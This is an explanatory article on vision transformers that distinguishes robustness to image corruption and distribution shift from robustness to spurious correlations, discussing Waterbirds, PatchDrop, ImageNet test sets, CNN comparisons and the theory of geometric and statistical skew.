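# Robustness to distribution shift and perturbation versus robustness to spurious correlations in vision transformers

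## What are the two kinds of robustness?

An image classifier assigns a picture one label from a fixed list. Researchers call a classifier robust if it still labels pictures correctly when conditions differ from those of its training. One kind of robustness is coping with damaged or unfamiliar pictures, and the other is not relying on misleading cues in the training data. Evidence for the first is easy to mistake for evidence for the second, and this has mattered especially for vision transformers, a family of image models introduced in 2020.

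Suppose a classifier sorts photographs of birds into waterbirds and landbirds. It labels a badly blurred photograph of a gull at sea "landbird", and it gives the same label to a sharp photograph of a gull in a forest clearing.

The blur caused the first mistake by removing the outline of the bill and the wing. The same photograph in focus would probably have received the right label. Noise, a covered-up region or an unfamiliar style of picture, such as a sketch, can cause similar mistakes. The second photograph is clear, and anyone who knows gulls would recognise the bird. The classifier mislabelled it because nearly every bird in front of trees in the training data was a landbird, so it learned to treat trees as a sign of landbirds. A sharper photograph would not correct this mistake, because the trees would still be in it.

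### From pixels to a label

A classifier has many adjustable values, called parameters. Training starts from a set of labelled images, the training set, and changes the parameters step by step to reduce the average error on those images. This average doesn't specify which parts of an image the classifier should use, so a rule based on trees is as good as a rule based on bills if it gives the right label equally often. A separate test set, not used in training, then measures how well the learned rule works on new images. In the simplest case, the test images come from the same source as the training images and in the same proportions. Both kinds of robustness concern test images that come from a different source or in different proportions.

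Until about 2020, the dominant design for image models was the convolutional network (CNN), which slides small filters across the picture, applying the same weights at every position. This builds in the assumptions that nearby pixels are related and that a pattern means the same thing wherever it appears. A CNN combines information from opposite corners of the picture only after many layers.

The vision transformer (ViT) drops most of this. *An Image is Worth 16x16 Words* (Dosovitskiy, Beyer and colleagues, 2020) applied the transformer, a design that language models use to process sequences of words, to a sequence of image patches. An image of height $H$ and width $W$, cut into square patches of side $P$, gives $N = HW/P^2$ patches. An image of 224 by 224 pixels with patches of 16 by 16 gives 14 rows of 14, or 196 patches. Each patch holds 16 × 16 × 3 = 768 colour values, which a learned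 linear map turns into a vector of fixed length. The model then adds to each vector a position embedding, a learned set of numbers that marks the patch's place in the sequence. At the start of training these embeddings carry no information about the two-dimensional layout, so the model has to learn from data which patches are neighbours. One extra vector, the class token, belongs to no patch. It passes through all the layers with the others, and its final state serves as a summary of the image, from which the last layer computes the label.

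Self-attention connects the patches. For every patch $i$, a self-attention layer computes a weight $a_{ij}$ for each patch $j$, based on how well their vectors match. The weights for patch $i$ add up to one. The layer then forms the weighted sum $\sum_j a_{ij} v_j$, where $v_j$ is a transformed copy of the vector for patch $j$, and adds the result to the vector for patch $i$. The same computation includes the class token. In practice, several of these computations run in parallel, and then a small network processes each vector separately. The base-size ViT repeats this cycle twelve times.

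Vision transformers differ from CNNs in two ways. Self-attention is global from the first layer, so a patch of forest in one corner can immediately affect the vector for a patch of feathers in the middle. The mixing weights also depend on the picture, whereas a CNN's filters stay the same for every input. Naseer, Ranasinghe and colleagues (2021) started from this second difference in *Intriguing Properties of Vision Transformers* and asked whether such flexibility helps a model handle what they called nuisances (occlusion, noise and changes in the style of the pictures). But the same flexibility might hurt when the training data are misleading. In *Are Vision Transformers Robust to Spurious Correlations?*, Ghosal, Ming and Li (2022) pointed out that a model that connects every patch to every other, and has few built-in assumptions to limit what it learns, might be more prone to learn an accidental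 link between a background and a label. Neither expectation follows strictly from the architecture, but they show why the same design could look promising for handling nuisances and worrying for spurious correlations.

A ViT has fewer built-in assumptions, so it has more to learn from examples. Few tasks come with enough of them, so ViTs are usually trained twice. Pre-training uses a large general collection, typically ImageNet (1.3 million photographs in 1,000 classes) or its superset ImageNet-21k (about 14 million in some 21,000 classes). Fine-tuning then continues the training on the smaller dataset of the actual task. Dosovitskiy and colleagues remove the final layer, which produced the pre-training labels, and attach a new one with one output per class of the new task, or two outputs in the case of the birds. Fine-tuning often uses larger pictures as well. Ghosal and colleagues, for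 example, used images of 384 by 384 pixels, which give 576 patches instead of 196 at the same patch size.

The pretraining data and the fine-tuning data could each contain misleading associations. For example, photographs of gulls on the web presumably often show the sea. In the standard experiments, researchers put a known association into the fine-tuning data, where they can control it.

### Core features, spurious features and groups

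Describing the second fault precisely requires separating the features that make a bird a waterbird from those that merely tend to accompany waterbirds. In *An Investigation of Why Overparameterization Exacerbates Spurious Correlations*, Sagawa, Raghunathan and colleagues (2020) call the first core features and the second spurious features. The shape of the bill and the webbing of the feet are core features because they belong to the kind of bird that the label names. Water behind the bird is a spurious feature. Ghosal and colleagues call core features invariant and spurious features environmental. They write an image as $x = \rho(z^{inv}, z^{e})$, where $\rho$ is a process, such as taking a photograph, that combines the invariant features $z^{inv}$ with the environmental features $z^{e}$. The classifier receives only the combined pixels.

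*Automated Background Swapping for Robustness against Spurious Backgrounds* (Roder and Schweighofer, 2026) defines spurious correlations through features that predict the label in training but have no causal link to it. Its example is a classifier that tells cows from camels by grass and sand. The association is real in such a dataset because most photographs of cows show green fields and most photographs of camels show desert, which *MaskTune* (Asgari Taghanaki, Khani and colleagues, 2022) attributes to selection bias and perhaps to camels' habits. *MaskTune* also notes that a spurious feature can be part of the object itself, as when a facial attribute correlates with the label. Removing the background does not remove such a feature.

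Each combination of label and spurious feature defines a group of images. With two labels and two backgrounds, there are four groups: landbirds on land, landbirds on water, waterbirds on land and waterbirds on water. When the training data contain a strong spurious correlation, most images fall in the groups that fit it. The smaller groups that break it are called minority groups. "Minority" refers only to their share of the training images, and landbirds on water may be common in the world.

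### Waterbirds and CelebA

In *Distributionally Robust Neural Networks for Group Shifts*, Sagawa, Hashimoto and colleagues (2019) built a dataset called Waterbirds to expose the bird classifier's fault in real models. It has become the standard test, and Roder and Schweighofer still used it in 2026.

To make the Waterbirds dataset, Sagawa and colleagues cut birds out of photographs in the CUB dataset and pasted them onto scenes from another dataset, Places. CUB supplies the species of each bird and a mask marking its pixels. Seabirds (such as albatrosses, gulls and puffins) count as waterbirds, as do waterfowl and similar species (such as mallards, grebes and the Pacific loon). All other species count as landbirds. Water backgrounds show ocean or a natural lake, and land backgrounds show bamboo or broadleaf forest. In the training set, 95% of waterbirds appear on water and 95% of landbirds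 appear on land, while the rest appear on the opposite background.

In the test set and the validation set, which researchers use to choose settings during development, half the birds of each kind appear on each background. *Mind the GAP* (2024) gives the counts for all the groups.

| Group | Training | Validation | Test |
|---|---|---|---|
| Landbird on land | 3,498 | 467 | 2,255 |
| Landbird on water | 184 | 466 | 2,255 |
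| Waterbird on land | 56 | 133 | 642 |
| Waterbird on water | 1,057 | 133 | 642 |
| All images | 4,795 | 1,199 | 5,794 |

A rule that ignores the bird and answers "waterbird" for water backgrounds and "landbird" for land backgrounds would correctly label 4,555 of the 4,795 training images in the table, or 95%. On the test set it would get exactly half right, with every image correct in the two groups that fit the correlation and none correct in the other two. If the test images had come in the same proportions as the training images, the rule would have scored 95% again, and the overall accuracy would not have revealed the problem. Researchers therefore often report worst-group accuracy, the accuracy on the group where the model does worst, which is zero for this rule.

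Only 240 training images pair a bird with a mismatched background, and just 56 of them show a waterbird on land. These 240 images are the only evidence in the training set that the label depends on the bird rather than the background. Roder and Schweighofer also ran a harsher version of the experiment that left these minority groups out of training entirely, so bird and background matched in every training image. A classifier that uses only the bird and one that uses only the background can both fit such data perfectly, and the labels provide no basis for preferring either.

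Researchers who paste birds onto background scenes know which feature is spurious and how strongly it correlates with the label. But the resulting dataset contains errors. Asgari Taghanaki and colleagues found that some of the background scenes already had birds in them, and that some landbirds were labeled as waterbirds because their species had similar names. *Right Regions, Wrong Labels* (2026) describes the general pattern this design follows, in which researchers construct training data where the label is strongly associated with a spurious attribute, then evaluate on data that break the association.

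The same pattern occurs with people in CelebA, a collection of celebrity portraits. In the version used by Sagawa, Hashimoto and colleagues, the label is blond or dark hair and the spurious feature is gender. Only 1,387 of the 162,770 training images show blond men. Ghosal, Ming and Li used grey hair as the label instead, and 3,208 of the 4,010 training images with that label show men.

### The claim that the two problems differ

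Many studies had already described ViTs as robust before anyone tested them on datasets designed to expose spurious correlations. In *Are Vision Transformers Robust to Spurious Correlations?*, published online in the *International Journal of Computer Vision* in October 2023, Ghosal and Li argued that those studies had addressed a different question. The earlier work examined perturbations and data shifts "during inference", when a trained model receives an image, whereas Ghosal and Li studied models whose training data contain spurious correlations. They called this robustness problem "fundamentally different", a phrase that was not in their 2022 preprint. There they had made the more modest claim that, unlike earlier researchers, they used such datasets.

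But timing alone does not distinguish the two faults. Relying on backgrounds does little harm until the classifier sees birds in unusual places, so the second fault also requires a change between training and test. *Large Learning Rates Simultaneously Achieve Robustness to Spurious Correlations and Compressibility* (2025) accordingly treats spurious correlations as a special case of distribution shift, the general term for any difference between training and test data. Training also affects the first fault, since a classifier trained on many blurred birds would presumably misread fewer of them. A more reliable difference is whether training rewarded a rule that caused the error. The classifier misread the blurred bird because the image contained too little information, not because training had taught it that blur means landbird. The image of the gull in the forest contained enough information,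 but the classifier applied a rule that had lowered its training error thousands of times.

This supports Ghosal and Li if "fundamentally different" means that the two faults have different causes. The phrase could also mean that success on one problem does not predict success on the other. That is a stronger claim, and it does not follow from the first, because a single trait might help with both. For instance, a model that identifies a bird by its shape could be harder to mislead with a forest background and also less affected by damage to the fine texture of the feathers.

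Some of the earlier tests come close to the border between the two kinds of robustness. In one, Naseer and colleagues blacked out the patches that carried the least information about the main object, mostly the background, and checked whether the classifier still labeled the image correctly. Passing this test shows that a classifier can do without the background, but not how it would handle a background that points to the wrong answer, such as a forest behind a waterbird.

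## What did the early studies of vision transformer robustness test, and what did they find?

In 2021, Naseer and colleagues published experiments, called PatchDrop, in which they blacked out patches of images. The results were striking early evidence that ViTs cope well with damaged images. Several other groups compared ViTs with CNNs in 2021 and 2022. Most found ViTs more robust, but the groups disagreed about whether this came from the architecture or the training. A few of the tests also involved cues that the models had picked up from their training data, with much less consistent results.

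### Blacking out patches

PatchDrop alters only the test images, after the classifier has been trained. The researchers black out some of each image's 196 patches by setting their pixels to zero, then check whether the classifier's top label is still correct. Removing 100 patches hides 51% of the image.

Naseer and colleagues choose the patches in three ways. In the random version, they pick patches at random and report the mean accuracy over five runs. In the foreground version, they target the main object using DINO, a ViT trained without labels whose attention tends to settle on that object. The attention in DINO's last layer gives each patch a share of the picture's "foreground information", and the researchers black out the highest-ranked patches that together hold, say, half of it. These can be few, since half of the foreground information may lie in a tenth of the pixels. In the background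 version, they black out the lowest-ranked patches instead.

The main comparison was between ResNet-50, a widely used CNN with 23 million parameters, and DeiT-S, a ViT with 22 million. Both had been trained on ordinary ImageNet photographs. DeiT-S is one of the data-efficient image transformers, a family of ViTs trained on ImageNet alone with heavy augmentation (random alterations of the training images). When the researchers removed half the patches at random, DeiT-S still labelled 70% of the validation images correctly, while ResNet-50 fell to 0.1%, the same as guessing among 1,000 classes. The larger DeiT-B reached 37% with 90% of the patches removed. ViTs also did better in the foreground and background versions of the test.

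Naseer and colleagues attributed the ViTs' robustness to self-attention, which lets the network draw on whichever patches remain. Their attention maps do show the later layers concentrating on the uncovered areas. They also measured how much removing patches changed each model's internal summary of an image, which was the final class token for the ViTs and the features just before the output layer for ResNet-50. A correlation of 1 would mean that the summaries of the intact and damaged images matched perfectly. With half the patches removed, the correlation was 0.77 for DeiT-B and 0.13 for ResNet-50, and with three quarters removed it fell to 0.56 and 0.07.

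The correlations show that little of the damage reached the class token, but they don't establish that self-attention was the reason, because the two models also differed in their training. The difference between ViTs and CNNs shrank considerably when the researchers used a grid of only 4 by 4, which made each black block large. Their explanation is that large blocks often hide everything that identifies the object, so no model can recognise it. Many small black squares, with all their artificial edges, may also be unusually disruptive for a CNN. The researchers largely ruled out that the black squares favoured ViTs by lining up with the patches that ViTs use, because shifting the grid, or blacking out single pixels instead of patches, gave similar trends. However, one large ViT lost much of its accuracy on the shifted grid.

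### Six test sets derived from ImageNet

A CNN trained only on ImageNet is a weak opponent for a ViT pre-trained on far more data. Paul and Chen (2021), in *Vision Transformers are Robust Learners*, therefore chose Big Transfer (BiT), a family of enlarged ResNets. The ViTs and BiTs in their main comparison had both been through pre-training on ImageNet-21k and fine-tuning on ImageNet. They ran the models on six test sets:

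- ImageNet-C applies corruptions such as noise, blur, fog and compression at five levels of severity.
- ImageNet-P applies subtler changes and records how often the model's answer flips.
- ImageNet-R contains paintings, embroidery and other renditions of ImageNet classes.
- ImageNet-A contains unaltered photographs that an earlier CNN mislabelled.
- ImageNet-O contains objects from classes outside the training set, for which a good model should report low confidence.
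- ImageNet-9 changes the backgrounds.

The usual score on ImageNet-C is the mean corruption error, which averages a model's errors relative to those of an early CNN, so lower is better. ViT L-16, a large ViT with 305 million parameters, scored 45.45, while BiT m-r101x3, with 388 million, scored 58.27 and a plain ResNet-50 scored 76.7. A method built specifically to withstand these corruptions scored 53.6, which is also worse than the ViT. But a training method called Noisy Student, which uses extra data and strong augmentation, reached 28.3, so training could matter at least as much as the choice between these two families. The ViTs' advantage did not extend to changes in contrast, and Paul and Chen had no explanation for this.

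ViT L-16 classified 28.10% of ImageNet-A images correctly. Paul and Chen give this as 4.3 times the accuracy of BiT m-r101x3, but the figures in their appendix imply 10.43% for that model, which makes the ratio 2.7. The 4.3 ratio roughly fits BiT m-r101x1, a much smaller network with 45 million parameters. The ViT is more accurate either way, but it is harder to say by how much, because ImageNet-A consists of photographs that a ResNet-50 got wrong. Such photographs may be harder for ResNets by design, as Bhojanapalli, Chakrabarti and colleagues pointed out in *Understanding Robustness of Transformers for Image Classification*, and BiT is a ResNet.

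Paul and Chen also masked square regions of 1,000 images. With half of each image masked, ViT L-16 got 60.4% right and BiT m-r101x3 got 52%. The transformer's lead was about 8 points, compared with 70 under PatchDrop. The two results can't be compared directly because the masks and models differed, but the smaller lead suggests that ResNet-50's near-total loss of accuracy was not typical of CNNs under every kind of occlusion.

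### Scale, and different types of shift

Bhojanapalli and colleagues varied the amount of pre-training data, comparing ViTs and ResNets pre-trained on ImageNet, ImageNet-21k, or JFT-300M (300 million images). All the models were then fine-tuned on ImageNet. When pre-trained only on ImageNet, the ViTs were less robust to corruption than ResNets of comparable size, and making them bigger did not help. With ImageNet-21k, most ViTs were more robust, and with JFT-300M they withstood most corruptions better than the ResNets. ViTs also gained more from added parameters, but in most tests only after pre-training on JFT-300M.

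In the same experiments, models that were more accurate than others on ordinary ImageNet photographs were generally also more accurate on the altered ones. Some of the apparent robustness may therefore reflect better image classification overall, because a model with higher accuracy on ordinary photographs can remain ahead on altered ones even if its accuracy falls by as much as another model's.

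Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, in *Delving Deep into the Generalization of Vision Transformers under Distribution Shifts*, allowed for this by reporting both accuracy on shifted images and how far it fell from accuracy on ordinary images. They sorted the shifts by what changes in the picture. A background shift replaces what is behind the object. A corruption shift disturbs individual pixels but leaves texture and shape recognisable. A texture shift replaces the object's surface pattern. A style shift, such as from photograph to sketch, can alter texture, shape and parts of the object at once.

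Zhang and colleagues compared DeiT models, which are ViTs, with BiT, a CNN based on ResNet-50. Under most types of shift, ViTs with the same number of parameters or fewer outperformed BiT by more than 5 percentage points. Their advantage was less clear under style shifts. Most ViTs were more accurate than BiT on the renditions in ImageNet-R, but their accuracy fell about as much as BiT's from photographs to renditions. Zhang and colleagues concluded that ViTs had no particular advantage in handling that shift.

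### The dispute over fair comparison

Bai, Mei and colleagues (2021), in *Are Transformers More Robust Than CNNs?*, objected that earlier studies had compared large ViTs with small CNNs and trained them differently. They compared DeiT-S with ResNet-50, training each for 100 passes through ImageNet. On ordinary images, DeiT-S reached 76.8% accuracy and ResNet-50 reached 76.9%.

Bai and colleagues first tested the models with adversarial attacks, which are tiny pixel changes computed to push a classifier towards a wrong answer. An attack of standard strength reduced both models' accuracy to 0%. The researchers then used adversarial training, in which a model learns from attacked images. After this, DeiT-S correctly classified 40.32% of images under a 100-step attack, compared with 32.26% for ResNet-50. But the two networks also used different activation functions, the simple functions that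 a network applies to its intermediate values. Giving ResNet-50 the smoother function that DeiT uses raised its score to 40.27% and eliminated the ViT's advantage.

Attacks that place a few textured patches on the picture gave a similar result. DeiT-S began far ahead of ResNet-50, at 47.7% against 19.7%, but ResNet-50 rose to 52.4% once its training included two of DeiT's augmentations. One of these, CutMix, pastes a piece of one training image into another. This casts some doubt on the PatchDrop result. DeiT's standard training includes CutMix, so DeiT-S may have coped with missing patches partly because it had seen patched-together pictures before. Bai and colleagues did not run PatchDrop, so this is only a conjecture.

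On unfamiliar and corrupted images, by contrast, the difference remained even when the training was matched. The table shows accuracy in per cent, except for ImageNet-C, where it shows mean corruption error. Stylized-ImageNet contains ImageNet pictures with their local textures removed.

| Model and training | ImageNet | ImageNet-A | ImageNet-C (lower is better) | Stylized-ImageNet |
|---|---|---|---|---|
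| ResNet-50, usual recipe | 76.9 | 3.2 | 57.9 | 8.3 |
| ResNet-50, DeiT recipe | 76.3 | 4.5 | 55.6 | 8.2 |
| ResNet-50, best recipe found | 75.7 | 6.3 | 52.3 | 10.8 |
| DeiT-S | 76.8 | 12.2 | 48.0 | 13.0 |

Bai and colleagues also trained each network to imitate the other's outputs. A ResNet-50 that imitated DeiT-S reached only 5.2% on ImageNet-A, while a DeiT-S that imitated ResNet-50 reached 10.9%. They concluded that the advantage came from the transformer's architecture and did not require a huge pre-training set. This seems to conflict with what Bhojanapalli and colleagues found for ViTs trained on ImageNet alone. The most likely reason is that DeiT's heavy augmentation makes up for some of the missing data, in which case the training recipe would again partly explain the robustness.

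In *Are Vision Transformers Always More Robust Than Convolutional Neural Networks?*, Pinto, Torr and Dokania (2021) doubted that the architecture explained transformers' robustness. They reported that in some relevant cases CNNs were competitive if their pre-training and fine-tuning resembled those of the transformers. In a longer study a year later, *An Impartial Take to the CNN vs Transformer Robustness Contest*, they criticised Bai and colleagues for using simple models and for cutting DeiT's usual training from 300 passes to 100, which made it perform worse than it could. This objection does little to undermine the results in the table, since a handicap for DeiT-S can't explain why it won, but it calls into question their relevance to someone who wants the most robust model available.

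Pinto and colleagues compared strong CNNs and transformers, each with its own standard training. The CNNs included ConvNeXt, a newer model that borrows many design choices from transformers but has no self-attention. On ImageNet-A, the largest ConvNeXt reached 61.11% accuracy, against 47.08% for ViT-L/16 (the same design as Paul and Chen's ViT L-16) and 59.52% for Swin-L, a transformer that computes attention within shifting windows. The largest ConvNeXt was also the most accurate of the 13 models on ImageNet-R, a set of sketches and a newly collected version of the ImageNet test set. It was slightly ahead on ordinary ImageNet images too, so its margin over Swin-L may partly reflect general accuracy. On other measures, such as how well a model's confidence matched its accuracy on shifted images, no model was consistently best.

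They also found that the choice of score could exaggerate a difference. ViTs had shown a large lead at recognising unfamiliar objects on ImageNet-O. On the score that earlier studies used, ViT-L/16 got 64.58 and the smallest BiT got 23.30. That score depends on how many familiar and unfamiliar images the test contains and on which of the two counts as the target. On a score that depends on neither, ViT-L/16 got 90.60, the smallest BiT got 65.17 and the largest ConvNeXt got 90.04.

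The two groups' findings are compatible. DeiT-S was more robust than a ResNet-50 trained in much the same way, and ConvNeXt, which has no self-attention, later matched or beat the transformers. Together, these results suggest that something in the transformer's design helped, but that self-attention was not necessary. Pinto and colleagues suggested that the design choices ConvNeXt borrowed from transformers might explain its results, but they called this speculation because the models differ in too many ways to isolate one cause.

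### Shape and texture

Nearly all of these results come from models that were trained on ordinary photographs and then tested on altered or new images. The researchers did not control which cues went with which labels during training, but some tests used images in which one learned cue conflicted with another.

The cue-conflict test checks whether a model classifies objects by shape or by texture. In ordinary photographs both cues correlate with the label, so a model can learn to use either. The test's pictures combine the shape of one object with the texture of another, such as the outline of a car with the surface of a clock. Naseer and colleagues measured shape bias, the fraction of correct decisions that follow the shape, and found it higher in DeiT-S than in ResNet-50. They then trained DeiT-S on stylized pictures, where texture is no longer a useful cue. Its shape bias rose to 0.93,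 comparable to that of humans, but its accuracy on ordinary ImageNet pictures was only 52.5%.

In the corruption tests, learning to rely on shape did not make models more robust, although such models might be expected to withstand damage to fine detail. The mean corruption error was 54.6 for the ordinary DeiT-S and 84.0 for the one trained on stylized pictures. Augmentation may explain much of this gap, since only the ordinary DeiT-S was trained with it. Two ResNet-50s, both trained without augmentation, allow a cleaner comparison. The error was 76.7 for the one trained on ordinary pictures and 77.3 for the one trained on stylized pictures.

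Patch size also had a mixed effect. Bhojanapalli and colleagues found that ViTs with 32×32-pixel patches followed shape more often than those with 16×16 patches, but did worse on corrupted and unfamiliar images. Two ViTs could also differ more from each other than from a ConvNeXt. In Pinto and colleagues' cue-conflict test, ViT-L/16 scored 47.19%, the largest ConvNeXt scored 36.95%, and the smaller ViT-B/16 scored 30.78%.

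### Backgrounds

The test closest to the waterbird problem was ImageNet-9, introduced in *Noise or Signal* (2020). Xiao, Engstrom and colleagues built it from ImageNet photographs grouped into nine broad classes, such as dog, bird, insect and vehicle, with 450 test images for each. They cut out the objects and pasted them onto backgrounds from other photographs. In the Mixed-Same version, the new background comes from a picture of the same class, so a bird still appears in front of a typical bird background. In Mixed-Rand, it comes from a random class and carries no information about the label. Both versions contain traces of cutting and pasting, so the difference in accuracy between them, called the background gap, reflects how much a model depends on a background that fits the class.

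Paul and Chen reported these results, in per cent:

| Model | Original | Mixed-Same | Mixed-Rand | Background gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 | 95.6 | 86.2 | 78.9 | 7.3 |
| BiT m-r101x3 | 94.32 | 81.19 | 76.62 | 4.57 |
| ViT L-16 | 96.67 | 88.49 | 81.68 | 6.81 |

They concluded that ViT is more robust to background changes than BiT. ViT was more accurate in every version of the test, but it had the larger background gap, which is the accuracy a model loses when the background changes from one of the right class to an uninformative one. Moving objects from their original background to a new one of the right class lowered BiT's accuracy by 13.1 points and ViT's by only 8.2. This step mostly tests whether a model can tolerate a crudely edited picture. When the background then stopped being informative, BiT lost another 4.6 points and ViT lost 6.8. BiT had fewer correct answers left to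 lose, but it also lost a smaller share of them. So ViT coped better with the editing but depended more on the background. ViT's background gap differs from ResNet-50's by half a point, or about 20 of the 4,050 test images, which is too small to mean much.

Xiao and colleagues also searched for adversarial backgrounds, which make the classifier name the background's class instead of the object's, and found one for 87.5% of the objects. They released a public challenge with the dataset, and Paul and Chen used it to test how the models handled objects vulnerable to such backgrounds. ResNet-50 scored 22.3%, ViT L-16 scored 20.02% and BiT only 3.78%. Paul and Chen were surprised that the ViT did worse than ResNet-50, and suspected that cutting the picture into patches makes it harder for a ViT to process important local structures.

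These rankings are hard to reconcile with the general claim that ViTs are robust. On ImageNet-C, ViT L-16 was far ahead of BiT, which was far ahead of ResNet-50. BiT came first on the background gap but last on the challenge, where ResNet-50 narrowly led. If robustness were a single property that ViTs had more of, the order should have changed less between tests.

Other studies did not settle which family depends less on backgrounds. Zhang and colleagues found smaller background gaps for their DeiT models than for their BiT. This was the opposite of Paul and Chen's result, but Zhang and colleagues used a much smaller BiT. They also trained a second BiT with DeiT's augmentations. It was more accurate than the first on pictures with changed backgrounds, but its background gap was larger, meaning it depended more on the background.

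When Pinto and colleagues repeated the measurement, BiT-R101x3 had a gap of 4.52 points, almost the same as before. The gap for ViT-L/16 was 4.00 instead of 6.81, which reversed the order of the two models. The architecture was the same, so the change presumably came from the trained copy and the way the images were prepared. The largest ConvNeXt had the smallest gap, at 2.93. The gap differed more between the two trained copies of ViT-L/16 than between the model families, so these results give little support to any claim about ViTs in general.

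Pinto and colleagues also put a shortcut into the training data. They joined a handwritten digit to a photograph of a vehicle, with a 0 always beside a car and a 1 always beside a truck, and fine-tuned all 13 models to tell the two combinations apart. Either half of the picture was enough to give the right label. At test time they replaced one half at random. Every model still scored above 95% with random photographs, but accuracy fell to between 48% and 53%, about chance, with random digits. Both the ViTs and the CNNs had learned the simple digit and largely ignored the vehicle. No training examples showed the digit to be the wrong cue, so the experiment shows a preference for simple features rather than a failure to learn from counterexamples. Self-attention could have connected the two halves of the picture from the first layer, but it did not lead the ViTs to use both.

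## Why does robustness to corruption say little about a model trained on biased data?

Corruption changes how an image looks but not which features occur together. A model that depends on a spurious feature can therefore keep giving right answers on corrupted images, as long as it can still detect the feature. The models that Pinto and colleagues fine-tuned on digits and vehicles would probably have passed a mild noise test, because an image of a 0 beside a car still shows both after mild noise is added.

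### How training creates the fault

Standard training lowers the average loss, a measure of error, over all training images, and the 240 minority images in Waterbirds are only 5% of them. A network that told the birds apart by shape with 94% accuracy in every group would make more mistakes on the training set than one that used only the background, which would be right 95% of the time.

In the paper that introduced Waterbirds, Sagawa and colleagues trained a ResNet-50 for one pass over the data, and its accuracy was close to that of this background rule. It averaged 93.8%, with each group weighted by its share of the training set, and scored 6.7% on the worst group.

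Longer training also removes the errors on the exceptions, but a network can do this without learning much about birds, by memorising details peculiar to each image, such as the position of a twig. After 300 passes, a ResNet-50 correctly labelled every training image, including all 240 exceptions, but only 60% of new images from the worst group.

*The Pitfalls of Memorization* (Bayat, Pezeshki et al., 2024) isolated this effect with artificial data. Each example had a core feature that always fitted the label and a spurious feature that fitted it in 90% of the training examples. The spurious feature had larger values, which made it quicker to learn, so the classifier learned it first and got the majority right. Its errors on the remaining minority then pushed it towards the core feature, and it eventually classified new minority examples correctly. In a variant, each example also carried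 its own random numbers. The classifier used these numbers to fit the minority, and its training loss fell to zero. No errors were left to push it towards the core feature, so it failed on new minority examples.

Bayat and colleagues conclude that spurious correlations do not always harm a network by themselves, but do when combined with memorisation. This holds in their artificial data, where the core feature is a single number that a classifier can easily learn, but it fits the Waterbirds results less well. Sagawa and colleagues trained a ResNet-50 with a strong penalty on large weights, which kept it from memorising. The network classified only 35.7% of the worst group correctly in training and 21.3% in testing. A network that can't fit all the training data fits the minority groups worst, because they contribute so little to the average loss.

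*Uncovering Memorization Effect in the Presence of Spurious Correlations* (You, Dai and colleagues, 2025) gives some direct evidence of memorisation inside networks. It tests a ResNet-50 trained on Waterbirds by switching off the few channels (the outputs of single filters) to which the loss is most sensitive. Switching off up to three channels changed training accuracy by at most 2.15 points on the majority groups, but by up to 11.96 points on the minority groups, which matches 22 of the 184 landbirds on water. Accuracy on new minority images stayed fairly stable. This suggests that the channels held details of particular training images, and not simply that minority images lie closer to the borderline between the labels, where any disturbance would flip more of them. The network had memorised only some of the exceptions, since it labelled just 48% of the landbirds on water correctly even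 in training. Its accuracy fell by about 12 points from training to test in both minority groups, and by less than 1.5 points in the majority groups. A small ViT also had a much larger gap between training and test accuracy in the minority groups.

A network with room to memorise could still have used the bird for most images and memorised only the hardest ones. In their study of overparameterization (making networks larger than fitting the training data requires), Sagawa and colleagues suggest that large networks tend towards solutions that require less memorisation. If a rule based on the bird left 400 training images to memorise and a rule based on the background left 240, the background rule would require less. Their simulations support this. Large models did worse than small ones on the worst group when the majority was large and the spurious feature was clearer than the core feature,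 but did better when the majority and minority groups were the same size.

### Geometric and statistical skew

This explanation assumes that the core feature is noisy, so that a rule based on it leaves many images to memorise. Nagarajan, Andreassen and Neyshabur (2020), in *Understanding the failure modes of out-of-distribution generalization*, asked why models rely on spurious features even when the core feature predicts the label perfectly. They studied linear classifiers, which multiply each feature by a weight and add up the results. They traced this reliance to two properties of biased data, which they named geometric skew and statistical skew.

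Both are easiest to see with two features. Let $y$ be +1 for a waterbird and −1 for a landbird. Let $x_{bird}$ measure how much the bird looks like a waterbird, and let $x_{back}$ be +1 for water and −1 for land. The classifier computes the score $w_{bird}x_{bird} + w_{back}x_{back}$ and predicts "waterbird" if the score is positive. Under certain conditions, training by gradient descent (small repeated steps that reduce the loss) eventually leads to the max-margin classifier. This classifier has the smallest sum of squared weights among those that give every waterbird in the training data a score of at least 1 and every landbird a score of at most −1.

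Suppose first that every bird is typical, so $x_{bird} = y$. Birds on matching backgrounds require $w_{bird} + w_{back} \geq 1$, and birds on conflicting backgrounds require $w_{bird} - w_{back} \geq 1$. The smallest weights that satisfy both are $w_{bird} = 1$ and $w_{back} = 0$. The max-margin classifier therefore ignores the background, even if only one image in a thousand has a conflicting one.

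**Geometric skew** arises when the majority groups contain harder examples than the minority groups. A group of thousands is likely to include some odd-looking birds, while a group of 56 may have none. Suppose the odd birds in the majority groups have $x_{bird} = 0.2y$, and every bird in the minority groups is typical. A classifier that uses only the bird needs $w_{bird} = 5$ to give the odd birds a score of 1, and the square of this weight is 25. If the classifier also uses the background, the conditions become $0.2w_{bird} + w_{back} \geq 1$ and $w_{bird} - w_{back} \geq 1$. The smallest solution is $w_{bird} = 5/3$ and $w_{back} = 2/3$, whose squares add up to only 3.2. This classifier gets every training image right, but it gives an odd waterbird on land a score of $0.2 \times 5/3 - 2/3 = -1/3$ and so classifies it as a landbird.

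The argument depends on larger sets of images being harder to separate. Nagarajan and colleagues confirmed this for MNIST, a collection of handwritten digits, and CIFAR-10, a collection of small photographs. The more images they used, the larger the weights that a classifier needed to separate the classes by core features alone. They suspect that larger sets simply include more rare and difficult images, but they did not prove it. Given this pattern, they proved that

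$$1 - 2\sqrt{\frac{\lVert w_{min}\rVert}{\lVert w_{all}\rVert}} \;\leq\; w_{back} \;\leq\; \frac{\lVert w_{all}\rVert}{\lVert w_{min}\rVert} - 1$$

where $\lVert w_{min}\rVert$ is the size of the weights needed to classify the minority images by core features alone, and $\lVert w_{all}\rVert$ is the size needed for all the images. As the minority shrinks, the ratio under the root approaches zero and the weight on the background must rise to about 1 or more. When the minority is as hard to classify as the whole set, the upper bound is zero, so the classifier does not follow the background.

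**Statistical skew** comes from the number of examples and can occur even when every bird is typical. Suppose 95 of 100 images have matching backgrounds and 5 have conflicting ones, and the weights $w_{bird}$ and $w_{back}$ both start at zero. In the first step, all 100 images raise $w_{bird}$, while 95 raise $w_{back}$ and 5 lower it, for a net of 90. After that step, $w_{back}$ is therefore 90% as large as $w_{bird}$. With 50 images of each kind, $w_{back}$ would still be zero.

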